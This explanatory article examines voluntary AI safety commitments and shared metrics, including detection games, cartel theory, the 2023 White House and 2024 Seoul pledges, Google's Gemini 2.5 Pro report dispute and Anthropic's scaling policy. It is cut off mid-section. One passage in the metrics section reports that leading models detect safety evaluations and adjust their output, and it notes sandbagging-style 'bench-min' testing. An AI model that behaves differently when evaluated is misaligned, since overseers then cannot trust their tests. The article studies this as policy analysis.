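# How long voluntary AI safety commitments last when they rest on shared metrics

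## What a voluntary commitment is and what a shared metric does for it

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise that an AI developer makes, without being legally required to, about how it will test, secure, delay or halt its most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers have made such promises since 2023, both individually and jointly. A promise still counts as voluntary if a law later penalizes breaking it, because the developer was free not to make it.

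Many of the promises depend on a number. For example, a developer may promise to add protections once a model passes a certain score or its training has used a certain amount of computation. The value that triggers the promised action is the *threshold*. The action is usually a *safeguard*, a measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as securing its weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run), limiting who may use it, or monitoring how people use it. Several developers have a *shared metric* when they agree to measure the same quantity in the same way and tie a promise to it.

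Companies might want a shared metric because restraint is expensive, especially for a company that practises it alone. In its November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI describes making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Outsiders can rarely see whether a rival is holding back. A metric that everyone calculates identically is one way to show them, and how long a promise lasts may depend a good deal on whether the metric can do this.

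### Who makes the promise

The simplest kind of commitment is a policy that one company writes, publishes and can rewrite. It is usually a safety framework, a document that sets thresholds and specifies the safeguards required at each, such as Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The policy may include an exit clause, which lets the developer relax a promise under stated conditions, such as a rival going ahead without equal safeguards.

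A joint pledge is a text that several developers sign, often at a government's invitation. It addresses each developer's fear of being undercut, because its rivals have promised the same thing. Joint pledges tend to be vague, because the wording has to be acceptable to the signatory that wants to promise least. OpenAI's proposal to set limits by perplexity would become a joint pledge if its competitors adopted it.

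Both kinds of commitment leave developers to judge their own conduct. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six arrangements for overseeing AI, from courtroom risk scores to the commitments of the leading developers, on six criteria drawn from political theory. The developers' individual and joint commitments rated worst, failing four of the six criteria, including accountability. Rost argues that developers choose the tests, run them and interpret the results, and that no outside body can demand a justification or impose a consequence. These are one analyst's ratings, and Rost concedes that the sample cannot show whether the commitments rated poorly because the models have become too advanced for their overseers or because the arrangements are simply weak.

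A company has more to lose by leaving a voluntary code tied to a law than by deleting a paragraph from its own policy. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers them a way to show that they meet those duties. Independent experts wrote the code, which the European Commission calls a voluntary tool. The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means. A company that leaves the code gives up these advantages and must still meet the duties.

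Environmental policy used voluntary commitments before AI safety did. An OECD report on voluntary approaches to pollution divided them into unilateral commitments, negotiated agreements and public voluntary schemes. *Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, from the Italian research foundation FEEM, used the same division and specified that polluters make the first, industry and public authorities make the second together, and environmental agencies make the third. These categories fit AI only loosely, since AI companies can sign a joint pledge without a public authority. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, a 2003 review based on case studies, concluded that the environmental effectiveness of such approaches was often questionable and their economic efficiency generally low.

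### The work a number does

Suppose a developer promises to stop training "if our models become dangerous". Nobody, including the developer's own staff, can tell on a given day whether the promise requires it to stop. Now suppose it promises that an outside firm will confirm the security of its weights before any training run above, say, 10^26 operations. This promise takes effect when the developer plans such a run. Outsiders who can learn the size of the run can see whether the developer kept its word, and if the developer and its critics disagree, they can use the shared measure to settle the dispute.

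A company under commercial pressure can argue that a promise does not apply yet, which is more comfortable than breaking it outright. That argument is harder to make when the metric gives a clear number than when the number is disputed.

The candidate metrics fall into three families: inputs, prediction error and measured capability. Inputs are what goes into a model, measured either as *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), or as *compute allocation*, the share of its computing power that a developer gives to a particular activity. Prediction error is how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It is usually measured as *perplexity*, whose logarithm is the model's average loss per token, so lower is better. Measured capability is what a model can do when tested. It can be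 a score on a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks, or a *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It can also be a *described threshold*, a capability described in words, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, which evaluators must judge to be present or absent.

### What a good metric needs

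*Validity* is how well the metric tracks the danger that the commitment addresses. Training compute tracks it imperfectly, because a developer can get better results from a finished model by letting it reason longer before it answers, which doesn't change the count of training operations.

*Comparability* means that the same reading means the same thing at two companies. Perplexity can fail this requirement because companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. That lowers the perplexity per token of Anthropic's models, so a naive comparison would place them closer to a common limit than they are.

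*Verifiability* is whether someone outside the company, such as an external auditor, can check the reading. Rost contrasts AI with nuclear inspection, where inspectors count centrifuges and measure isotopic ratios. AI capability offers nothing physical to count. A test can also show that a capability is present, but failing to find it does not prove that it is absent. A developer that promises to act once its model has a dangerous capability may therefore test for it in good faith and miss it.

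*Resistance to gaming* is whether a developer can change a metric's score without changing what the metric is meant to measure. Companies usually want high scores, but when a high score triggers costly safeguards, they have an incentive to score low so they can release the product. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI quoted in *OpenAI Learns to Limbo*, asks how much computation a model should get during a safety test if its ability grows with the computation it can use while answering. Allowing too little makes the model look less capable than it is, a tactic nicknamed "bench-min", according to the same essay. Models can also distort the results themselves, and Rost cites evidence that leading models detect safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy and adjust their output.

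It is hard to get all four at once. Training compute is fairly easy to count but only distantly related to actual harm. A threshold for biological weapons described in words is directly related to the harm, but experts can easily disagree about whether a model has reached it.

### Two developers who can watch each other

A simple game shows how much a voluntary commitment depends on observation. In each round, which might be one generation of models, two developers each choose to hold back or race. Each earns 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it earns 5 and the other earns less than 1, say 0. If they play only one round, each earns more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and earn 1 each instead of 3.

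Repetition helps because each developer can make its restraint conditional on the other's. Suppose both hold back until one observes a breach, then both race forever. Each values a payoff one round away at 0.8 of a payoff today, one two rounds away at 0.64, and so on. This discount factor of 0.8 can represent impatience or an 80% chance of another round.

Holding back is then worth

3 + 3(0.8) + 3(0.8)² + … = 3 / (1 − 0.8) = 15.

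A developer that defects against a rival who always notices gets 5 once, then 1 in every later round. Those later payoffs are worth 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 in the round they start, and 0.8 × 5 = 4 one round earlier, when the developer defects. Defecting is therefore worth 5 + 4 = 9 in total, and a sensible developer would not do it.

Now let the rival notice a breach with probability *q* in each round. The defector collects 5. Next round it faces one of two situations: the rival has noticed, and the rest of the game is worth 5, or the rival has not, and the defector is back where it started. Writing *D* for the value of defecting,

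D = 5 + 0.8 × [5q + (1 − q)D], which gives D = (5 + 4q) / (0.2 + 0.8q).

If defection is certain to be detected, *D*, the value of defecting, is 9, as before. It rises to 11.7 when the chance of detection is 50% per round, and to exactly 15 at 25%, which equals the value of holding back. Below 25%, defecting is worth more than holding back, and at 10% it is worth 19.3. The payoffs are the same in every case, so *D* rises only because the developers are less able to see what each other is doing.

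Missed breaches are half of the problem. A metric can also sound an alarm when both sides have behaved. Suppose this happens in 10% of rounds, and that a false alarm sets off the same permanent retaliation as a real one. The value of holding back, *V*, becomes

V = 3 + 0.8 × [0.1 × 5 + 0.9V] = 3.4 + 0.72V, so V = 3.4 / 0.28 ≈ 12.1.

Restraint now lasts ten rounds on average, and has only a 35% chance of getting through ten rounds without an alarm. The false alarms also make the agreement less worth protecting. Defecting for a single round immediately gains a developer 2 extra and raises the chance of an alarm from 10% to *q*, but an alarm now means a drop from 12.1 to 5, rather than from 15 to 5. On these numbers, *q*, the chance of detection, has to reach 45% per round to deter defection, up from 25%. In general, it has to be at least 25% plus twice the false-alarm rate. Certain detection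 is therefore just enough when the false-alarm rate is 37.5%, and no chance of detection is high enough above that rate.

The game leaves out a great deal. It has only two players, and false alarms would be more frequent with more developers. A false-alarm rate of 10% for a pair is roughly 5% for each developer, so six developers would produce at least one false alarm in about 26% of rounds. The players are also equals, whereas in practice a company that trails the field may have more to gain from a sprint than the leader does, and less to lose from a general race.

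The third omission, which may be the most serious, is the possibility of a permanent win. If one burst of racing could win the whole market for good, there would be no later rounds in which to punish it. In the game, a shorter future means a lower discount factor, and below 0.5 restraint fails even when every breach is detected.

### How cooperation can break down with no cheat

Economists studied a similar problem in price-fixing cartels long before AI companies faced this one. Each cartel member has promised to produce less than it would like, and none can see how much the others produce. Clarke (1983) credits George Stigler with observing in 1964 that apparent cheating on such a deal may be only an outlier in the data.

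James Friedman had already shown that permanent retaliation, as in the game above, can hold a cartel together. In his model, though, firms observe one another so well that nobody cheats and the punishment never happens. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, thought this resulted from assuming certainty, and built a model without that assumption. Firms in their model agree to restrict output, but they can observe only the market price, not one another's production. The price depends on total production and on a random shock to demand, so a low price might mean that somebody overproduced or that demand was weak.

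The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, they restrict output. When the price falls below it, they return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume the agreement, whatever prices did in between. A firm tempted to overproduce weighs the extra profit today against a slightly higher chance of pushing the price below the trigger. The agreement holds when these exactly balance for every firm.

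In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and each firm can work out that no other has, so when the price drops they all know that weak demand is the cause. They still start a price war, because if they let the low price pass, the threat of punishment would be empty and overproducing would be profitable from then on. Price wars therefore keep breaking out among firms that have all kept their word. These wars keep the agreement going, though an observer might mistake each one for the cartel's collapse. Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices in which the chance of a dip below the trigger price is 2.5% in a normal week and each price war lasts ten weeks. The cartel then spends about ten weeks of every fifty in price wars. Those parameters are close to the ones Porter estimated for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

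Their punishments end, unlike permanent retaliation, and the two-developer game shows the benefit of this. The table repeats the earlier calculations for retaliation that lasts two rounds, after which both developers return to restraint. The last column gives the minimum chance, per round, that a breach must have of setting off the alarm for the threat to deter it.

| Retaliation | False alarms per round | Value of holding back | Detection needed |
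|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | none | 15.0 | 25% |
| Permanent | 10% | 12.1 | 45% |
| Two rounds | none | 15.0 | 69% |
| Two rounds | 10% | 13.7 | 89% |

A short punishment reduces the harm from false alarms, but it also deters real breaches less, so the metric has to catch far more of them. Firms can also limit the harm from punishments by asking less of each other. Green and Porter note that a cartel choosing its trigger sensibly will give up some profit in normal times to have fewer and shorter price wars. The counterpart in AI would be a looser limit than developers would choose if they could observe each other perfectly. The rule itself can be simple. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, proved that an optimal symmetric agreement in this model needs only two production levels and two sets of prices.

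Green and Porter acknowledge that their assumptions are restrictive, and only some of them fit AI development. They assume an industry that is stable over time, which AI development is not. They also assume that firms cannot tell which of them may have cheated, so punishment falls on everyone. A return to racing would similarly hurt developers that kept the pledge as well as those that broke it. Finally, the firms must all observe the same variable, or they could not agree on whether they are cooperating or punishing. This is the most useful part of the paper for understanding a shared metric. If each developer judges its rivals by a private measure, one may see a breach where the others see none, and then they disagree about whether the pledge is still in force.

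### Sanctions in a race with a finish line

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds a large prize for finishing first, which the repeated game lacks. Two developers race to complete a number of development steps. In each round, each developer either takes safety precautions, which cost something and keep it at normal speed, or skips them, which costs nothing and makes it faster. The developers split a modest market income each round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins the prize, and they share it if they tie. A developer that skipped precautions risks a disaster that would wipe out everything it gained.

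The paper's main settings are a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 steps, and unsafe development at one and a half times the normal speed. With a 60% chance of disaster, its formulas give two safe developers an average payoff of 51 each per round. If only one skips precautions, it gets about 61 and its safe rival gets 0.6. If both skip them, each gets about 31. This is the same dilemma as in the earlier game, and nearly all of the temptation to skip precautions comes from the prize.

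The dilemma exists only at intermediate levels of risk, which for these settings means a disaster probability between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers choose safety without outside pressure. Skipping precautions is better below it, both for each developer and for the two together. A blanket penalty on unsafe development therefore helps in the middle range but does harm in the low one, where it discourages work that would have been beneficial. Early in a technology's life, a regulator may not know which range applies.

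Han and colleagues therefore let two developers choose, before the race, whether to agree to act safely. The agreement stands only if both accept. A developer that stays out may take risks without penalty. If a developer signs and then skips precautions, either its partner slows it down and loses some speed too, or an outside institution slows it down without slowing the partner. The simulated population has 100 developers, who follow fixed strategies and tend to copy those doing better than themselves. The strategies include signing and cheating, refusing openly, and signing while being ready to punish. The punishers skip precautions themselves when a rival will not sign.

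Over the long run, the population adopted the behaviour that served it best in each risk band. Open refusers took over where risk was low. Punishing signatories took over in the lower part of the middle band, where they beat the refusers because they avoided being the only safe developer in a race. At higher risk, developers acted safely without signing anything. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing, though a weaker penalty brought weaker results in the middle band. Letting developers stay out of the commitment removed the over-regulation that blanket penalties had caused.

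When punishing a breach slowed the punisher as much as the offender, some developers that signed the agreement and then broke it could survive. Safety in the middle band improved when the punisher lost only 0.3 units of speed and the offender lost 1. Han and colleagues conclude that a self-policed agreement needs an effective way to punish breaches, and they suggest damage to a violator's public reputation as one possibility.

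In Han and colleagues' model, "voluntary" means only that developers are free to sign the agreement, which then binds them. Most AI safety commitments are voluntary in a broader sense, because a company can usually amend a policy it has published. In the model, this would let a signatory become an open refuser halfway through the race and escape the sanction. Han and colleagues suggest enforcing the agreement through legal contracts, but most promises by AI developers have no comparable enforcement.

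The model also assumes that a partner or an institution detects every breach, punishes it in the following round and never raises a false alarm, so it cannot show what would happen if two companies interpreted a metric differently. It counts only the developers' payoffs, and a disaster harms only the company that caused it. Counting the public's losses would change the finding that recklessness is collectively best when risk is low. Finally, the results come from chosen parameters and a population of a hundred developers that interact in pairs and imitate one another. The few firms leading AI development can plan ahead, change course in the middle of a race and lobby whoever is supposed to punish them, and the paper has no data on how real firms behave.

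## The White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024

In the models just described, developers know what they have promised and have some way of telling whether a rival has kept its word. Under the first two joint pledges on AI safety, developers had little clarity about what they had promised and little means of checking on rivals. Much of the White House pledge of 2023 covered only AI models above a certain level of power, but there was no agreed way to measure power. Companies that signed the Seoul pledge of 2024 promised to keep risks below a limit that each company set for itself.

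### A pledge about models "more powerful" than the frontier

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments. They promised to:

1. have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour before release, which is known as red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
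3. protect unreleased model weights, including from their own employees;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for instance through watermarks;
6. report publicly what their models can do, where they fail and which uses suit them;
7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

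Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies meant the pledge to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought the pledge notable for explicitly targeting the most capable models. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* limits any commitment that mentions particular models to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of released models that a new one would have to surpass to be covered.

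Applying that phrase requires ranking models by overall power, and the pledge contains no measure of it. Suppose the best existing model scores 60 on a programming test and 60 on a biology test, and a new model scores 70 and 50. If the two tests count equally, the models tie and the new one is out of scope, but giving programming slightly more weight brings it into scope. A company that would rather not publish a safety report could choose weights or tests that keep its model out of scope.

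It is also unclear which date "current" refers to. If it means July 2023, every later model more powerful than GPT-4 and its contemporaries is in scope. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) took the clause to cover only the next generation of models, and the think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that it excluded models only as capable as GPT-4. If the frontier instead moves as new models are released, only a model that surpasses all existing ones is in scope. A rival model that matches it a month later is not covered, although it is just as dangerous.

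OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report OpenAI's explanation that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. OpenAI also advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. On those claims, the model was probably in scope if the frontier is read as fixed at July 2023, and out of scope if it is read as moving with newer models.

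When the second group of companies signed, the White House changed the clause to compare a new model with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Companies no longer had to compare their models with one another's, and the clause now also covered models that only caught up with a rival's. Each company still judged for itself whether its new model was more powerful than its last.

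Loose wording also weakened the commitments. A year after the announcement, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work. He thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting flaws, but not for cases where someone persuades a model to help with misuse. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, though the pledge specifically mentions this. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

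### Scoring sixteen companies on their own documents

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) published the first comprehensive check two years after the pledge, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a verbatim excerpt from the pledge. For the commitment on risks to society, the indicators were whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Across 16 companies, there were 480 items to score. Two of the researchers scored each item independently, using only material the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements.

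The average company satisfied 52% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The companies did worst at protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

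Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the pledge better, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Signing early may not explain the gap, though. Six of the seven early signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and they took the top six places. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the later group's average.

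The method's main weakness is that it scores undisclosed practices as failures. A company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Describing defences in detail can also help a thief. The 17% is therefore a poor estimate of how well companies protect their weights, and better evidence of how little outsiders could find out. Companies could probably have disclosed more, since each of the three indicators on weight security was met by at least one company.

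Other features of the method raise scores. The commitment on AI-generated audio and images has the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no such models passed automatically. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children for partnering with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company may also publish a description of a practice without following it.

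Scoring also took a good deal of judgement. The two scorers agreed on 75.6% of items before discussion. Two people who each said yes to half the items at random would agree about 50% of the time, so this is decent agreement, but the scoring was far from mechanical. The average score for protecting weights also depends on how one company, Palantir, is marked. It is 23% in one of the paper's tables, which gives Palantir full marks, and 17% in the headline figure, which counts Palantir among the eleven companies that scored zero.

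Wang and colleagues also faced the problem of scope, because they had to decide which of each company's models to examine. They chose the flagship, the model they judged most prominent or capable. Their study gives a reasonable ranking of how openly companies account for the pledge, but it cannot show whether the pledge changed what the companies did. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, which it had commercial reasons to do anyway.

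### The Seoul promise to stay below a limit

The British and South Korean governments announced the second pledge at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The first sixteen companies to sign it came from a wider range of countries than the White House signatories, and included Zhipu from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea and Mistral from France. Four more companies joined later.

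The central promise of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is that each company will set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. The company will also assess whether a model has crossed or is approaching those thresholds, and explain how it will keep risks below them. If it cannot keep risks below the thresholds, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company was to publish a safety framework covering all this before the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

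The Seoul commitments are far stronger on paper than the White House pledge, which never required a company to hold back a model. Their definition of a frontier model is also better, because it covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones and so includes those of a company that has only caught up. Someone still has to decide when a model has caught up.

The thresholds are the weak point of the Seoul commitments, because a company whose model crosses one can raise the threshold instead of withholding the model. Companies could define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards around the model or by how people would use it. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that they would take advice from trusted bodies, including their governments "as appropriate", but no one had to approve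 the thresholds they set. They could also change their approach later if they published their reasons, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it revised its promise to pause.

### Who published a framework, and what the frameworks share

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to the December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR is a research nonprofit that tests AI models and introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

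Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before they signed. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* dates the company's first version to 17 May 2024, four days before the pledge. Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon followed, while xAI had only a draft at first. An earlier version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all of these. That version still includes the test edition of OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI replaced in mid-April 2025, so the listed documents were out no later than about two months after the Paris summit. Nvidia is missing from that version, so it appears to have been late, and xAI also finished its framework later.

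Six signatories had published nothing that METR counted: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices but set out no framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework about AI that runs on devices. The pledge contains no penalty for missing the deadline.

All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy, and eleven cover the security of model weights. The more demanding parts are less common. Nine frameworks contain capability thresholds, nine describe conditions for halting deployment and eight describe conditions for halting development. Only six of the twenty Seoul signatories have published frameworks with all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. A framework without capability thresholds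 does not necessarily break the Seoul pledge, because the signatories could define thresholds in other ways.

The frameworks also differ in which dangers they cover. They most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Meta's framework, as METR recorded it in December 2025, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not automated research. A model that could do the work of Meta's AI researchers would therefore cross no threshold at Meta, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have thresholds for this capability.

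Companies set different thresholds even for the same risk. The table gives the wording that five of them used in late 2025 for a model that helps people make biological or similar weapons.

| Company | Who gets help | What the help achieves | Baseline in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | None |
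| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | People or groups with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |
| Microsoft | People of medium skill, such as those with a science education | Developing and delivering a known weapon | None |
| G42 | An individual with only introductory experience of biology | Developing a biological weapon | None |

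Suppose a model can help a science graduate grow a known pathogen but not turn it into a usable weapon. It may well reach OpenAI's threshold, but it probably doesn't reach Anthropic's or Microsoft's, which also require help with deploying or delivering a weapon. Whether it reaches Google DeepMind's depends on an estimate of expected harm. The companies also describe the graduate differently, since Microsoft's "medium-skilled" person has about the education that Anthropic calls "basic". Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave further room for disagreement, and METR (2025), an earlier edition of METR's comparison, noted that there was no consensus on the acceptable level of risk.

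METR found that most of the frameworks rely on descriptions like these, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. Microsoft defended its qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is still developing. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated twelve frameworks and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

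Some of the frameworks have since become more detailed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. California's Senate Bill 53 now makes part of the pledge mandatory by requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but it still lets them define the thresholds.

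### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "deployment"

The best-documented accusation that a company broke the Seoul pledge concerned a missing safety report rather than a threshold. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as an experimental version, without publishing a safety report. Kavukcuoglu (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, announced on behalf of Google DeepMind that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On Google's own account, then, the model was at the frontier, so both pledges applied to it.

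Google gave two explanations over the following days. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that a spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report would follow. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was experimental. She said Google would collect feedback from a limited release and publish its safety test results when the model went into production. But Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days earlier, as TIME reported.

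The first safety document, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), is dated 16 April, 22 days after the release. On the same day, Google made the model available as "Preview" instead of "Experimental". *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, calls the two versions essentially the same. The card had only a brief section on safety tests. The next day, Kahn and Nolan quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who called it "meager" and thought Google might not have finished its tests. Google told them that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

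On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. It reported "significant" improvement in areas including hacking, though not to a dangerous level, and mentioned outside testers without naming them. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, dates a longer report to late June. This was probably the full technical report that Google had promised to publish once the Gemini 2.5 series was generally available, so the June date and TIME's April date seem to refer to different documents.

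PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, brought the accusation to a wider public on 29 August. News reports counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, and the published letter now has 63, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The parliamentarians alleged that Google had released the model without the transparency it had promised, and objected that it had refused to say whether the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had taken part in testing. (TIME and Nolan both date the Seoul summit to February 2024, but the UK government published the commitments on 21 May.)

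The charge of lateness is hard to prove from the Seoul text. Signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment and to be publicly transparent about how they carried out the pledge, but they set no deadline for a report. The letter is also slightly inaccurate about the timing, since it says the model card appeared a month after release. The White House pledge supports the critics' case better, because its signatories promised reports for major public releases within scope. Nolan and Kahn thought Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified.

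Whether Google tested the model properly before release is even harder to settle. Google said it had, and the Seoul commitments include outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Google later told TIME that it had given the model to the AI Security Institute and to outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But the Institute received the model only after 25 March, so it could not have influenced the decision to release it.

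The critics have a stronger case under the eighth paragraph of the pledge, in which companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. Google could have satisfied this by saying that the Institute had not tested the model before release. The pledge sets no deadline for this explanation either, but Google left direct questions from reporters unanswered in April and named the Institute publicly only around the time of the letter, five months after the release.

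Google replied to the letter that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. Its April argument that an experimental release is different from a production launch has some merit, because companies learn from limited trials and requiring every report on release day might lead them to rush the tests. But this trial was open to anyone, and Google alone decided when to remove the experimental label. If a company's duties depend on such a label, it can put them off for as long as it likes. The parliamentarians therefore asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to commit to a timetable for safety reports and to name the testers of each model.

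This dispute was about which event triggered the promise, and the Seoul text does not define deployment. It also names no body to decide whether a signatory has complied, so nobody had the authority to settle it. The dispute would have arisen even if every company had measured capability in the same way, because Google had said publicly that its model was the best and nobody disputed the release date.

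Other companies had similar delays. TIME noted that OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, released in February 2025, and that xAI had still published none for Grok 4, released in July. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that his group was also concerned about other apparent violations but had focused on Google because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London.

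## Anthropic's promise to pause and its revision in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit (Anthropic, 2023). It promised to pause scaling, meaning any work that makes models more capable, or to delay releases whenever it could build models faster than it could meet the safety requirements for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, described this promise as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The promise did not depend on rivals doing the same. Anthropic withdrew it after 29 months, on 24 February 2026.

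### Safety levels and the testing interval

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. A chess program belonged to the first level because it obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, which Anthropic took to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, belonged to the second. It showed early signs of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic judged that its help was too unreliable, or too close to what a search engine offers, to add much risk. A model would reach the third level if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

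Each level had its own safeguards. Before training a third-level model, Anthropic would have to secure its weights well enough that hackers without state backing would be unlikely to steal them. Before releasing one, it would have to have leading experts try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from the model. Anthropic had not yet defined the fourth level but promised to do so before training a third-level model.

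A company can keep such a promise only if it tests often enough to notice when a model is nearing the point at which it must pause. Anthropic set the interval between tests in *effective compute*, which is roughly the computation needed to train an equally good model without improvements in technique. Suppose a developer needs 4 × 10^25 operations to reach a certain quality, and a year later a better method reaches it with 10^25. The newer model's effective compute is still 4 × 10^25. Effective compute therefore reflects better methods, which a plain count of operations misses. Anthropic planned to track it through a measure of performance, such as cross-entropy loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on a test set.

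Anthropic had to test a model every time its effective compute quadrupled, and also every three months, because fine-tuning and new tools can improve a model after its main training. It wanted the tests to raise an alarm early, at about a sixth of the effective compute at which danger begins. Suppose danger begins at 6 units and the alarm threshold is 1. A test just below 1 raises no alarm, so the alarm comes at the next test, just below 4. Effective compute can then grow by another half before it reaches the danger point, which leaves the evaluators time to finish their work. If the tests had come at every eightfold increase, the model could have passed the danger point between two of them.

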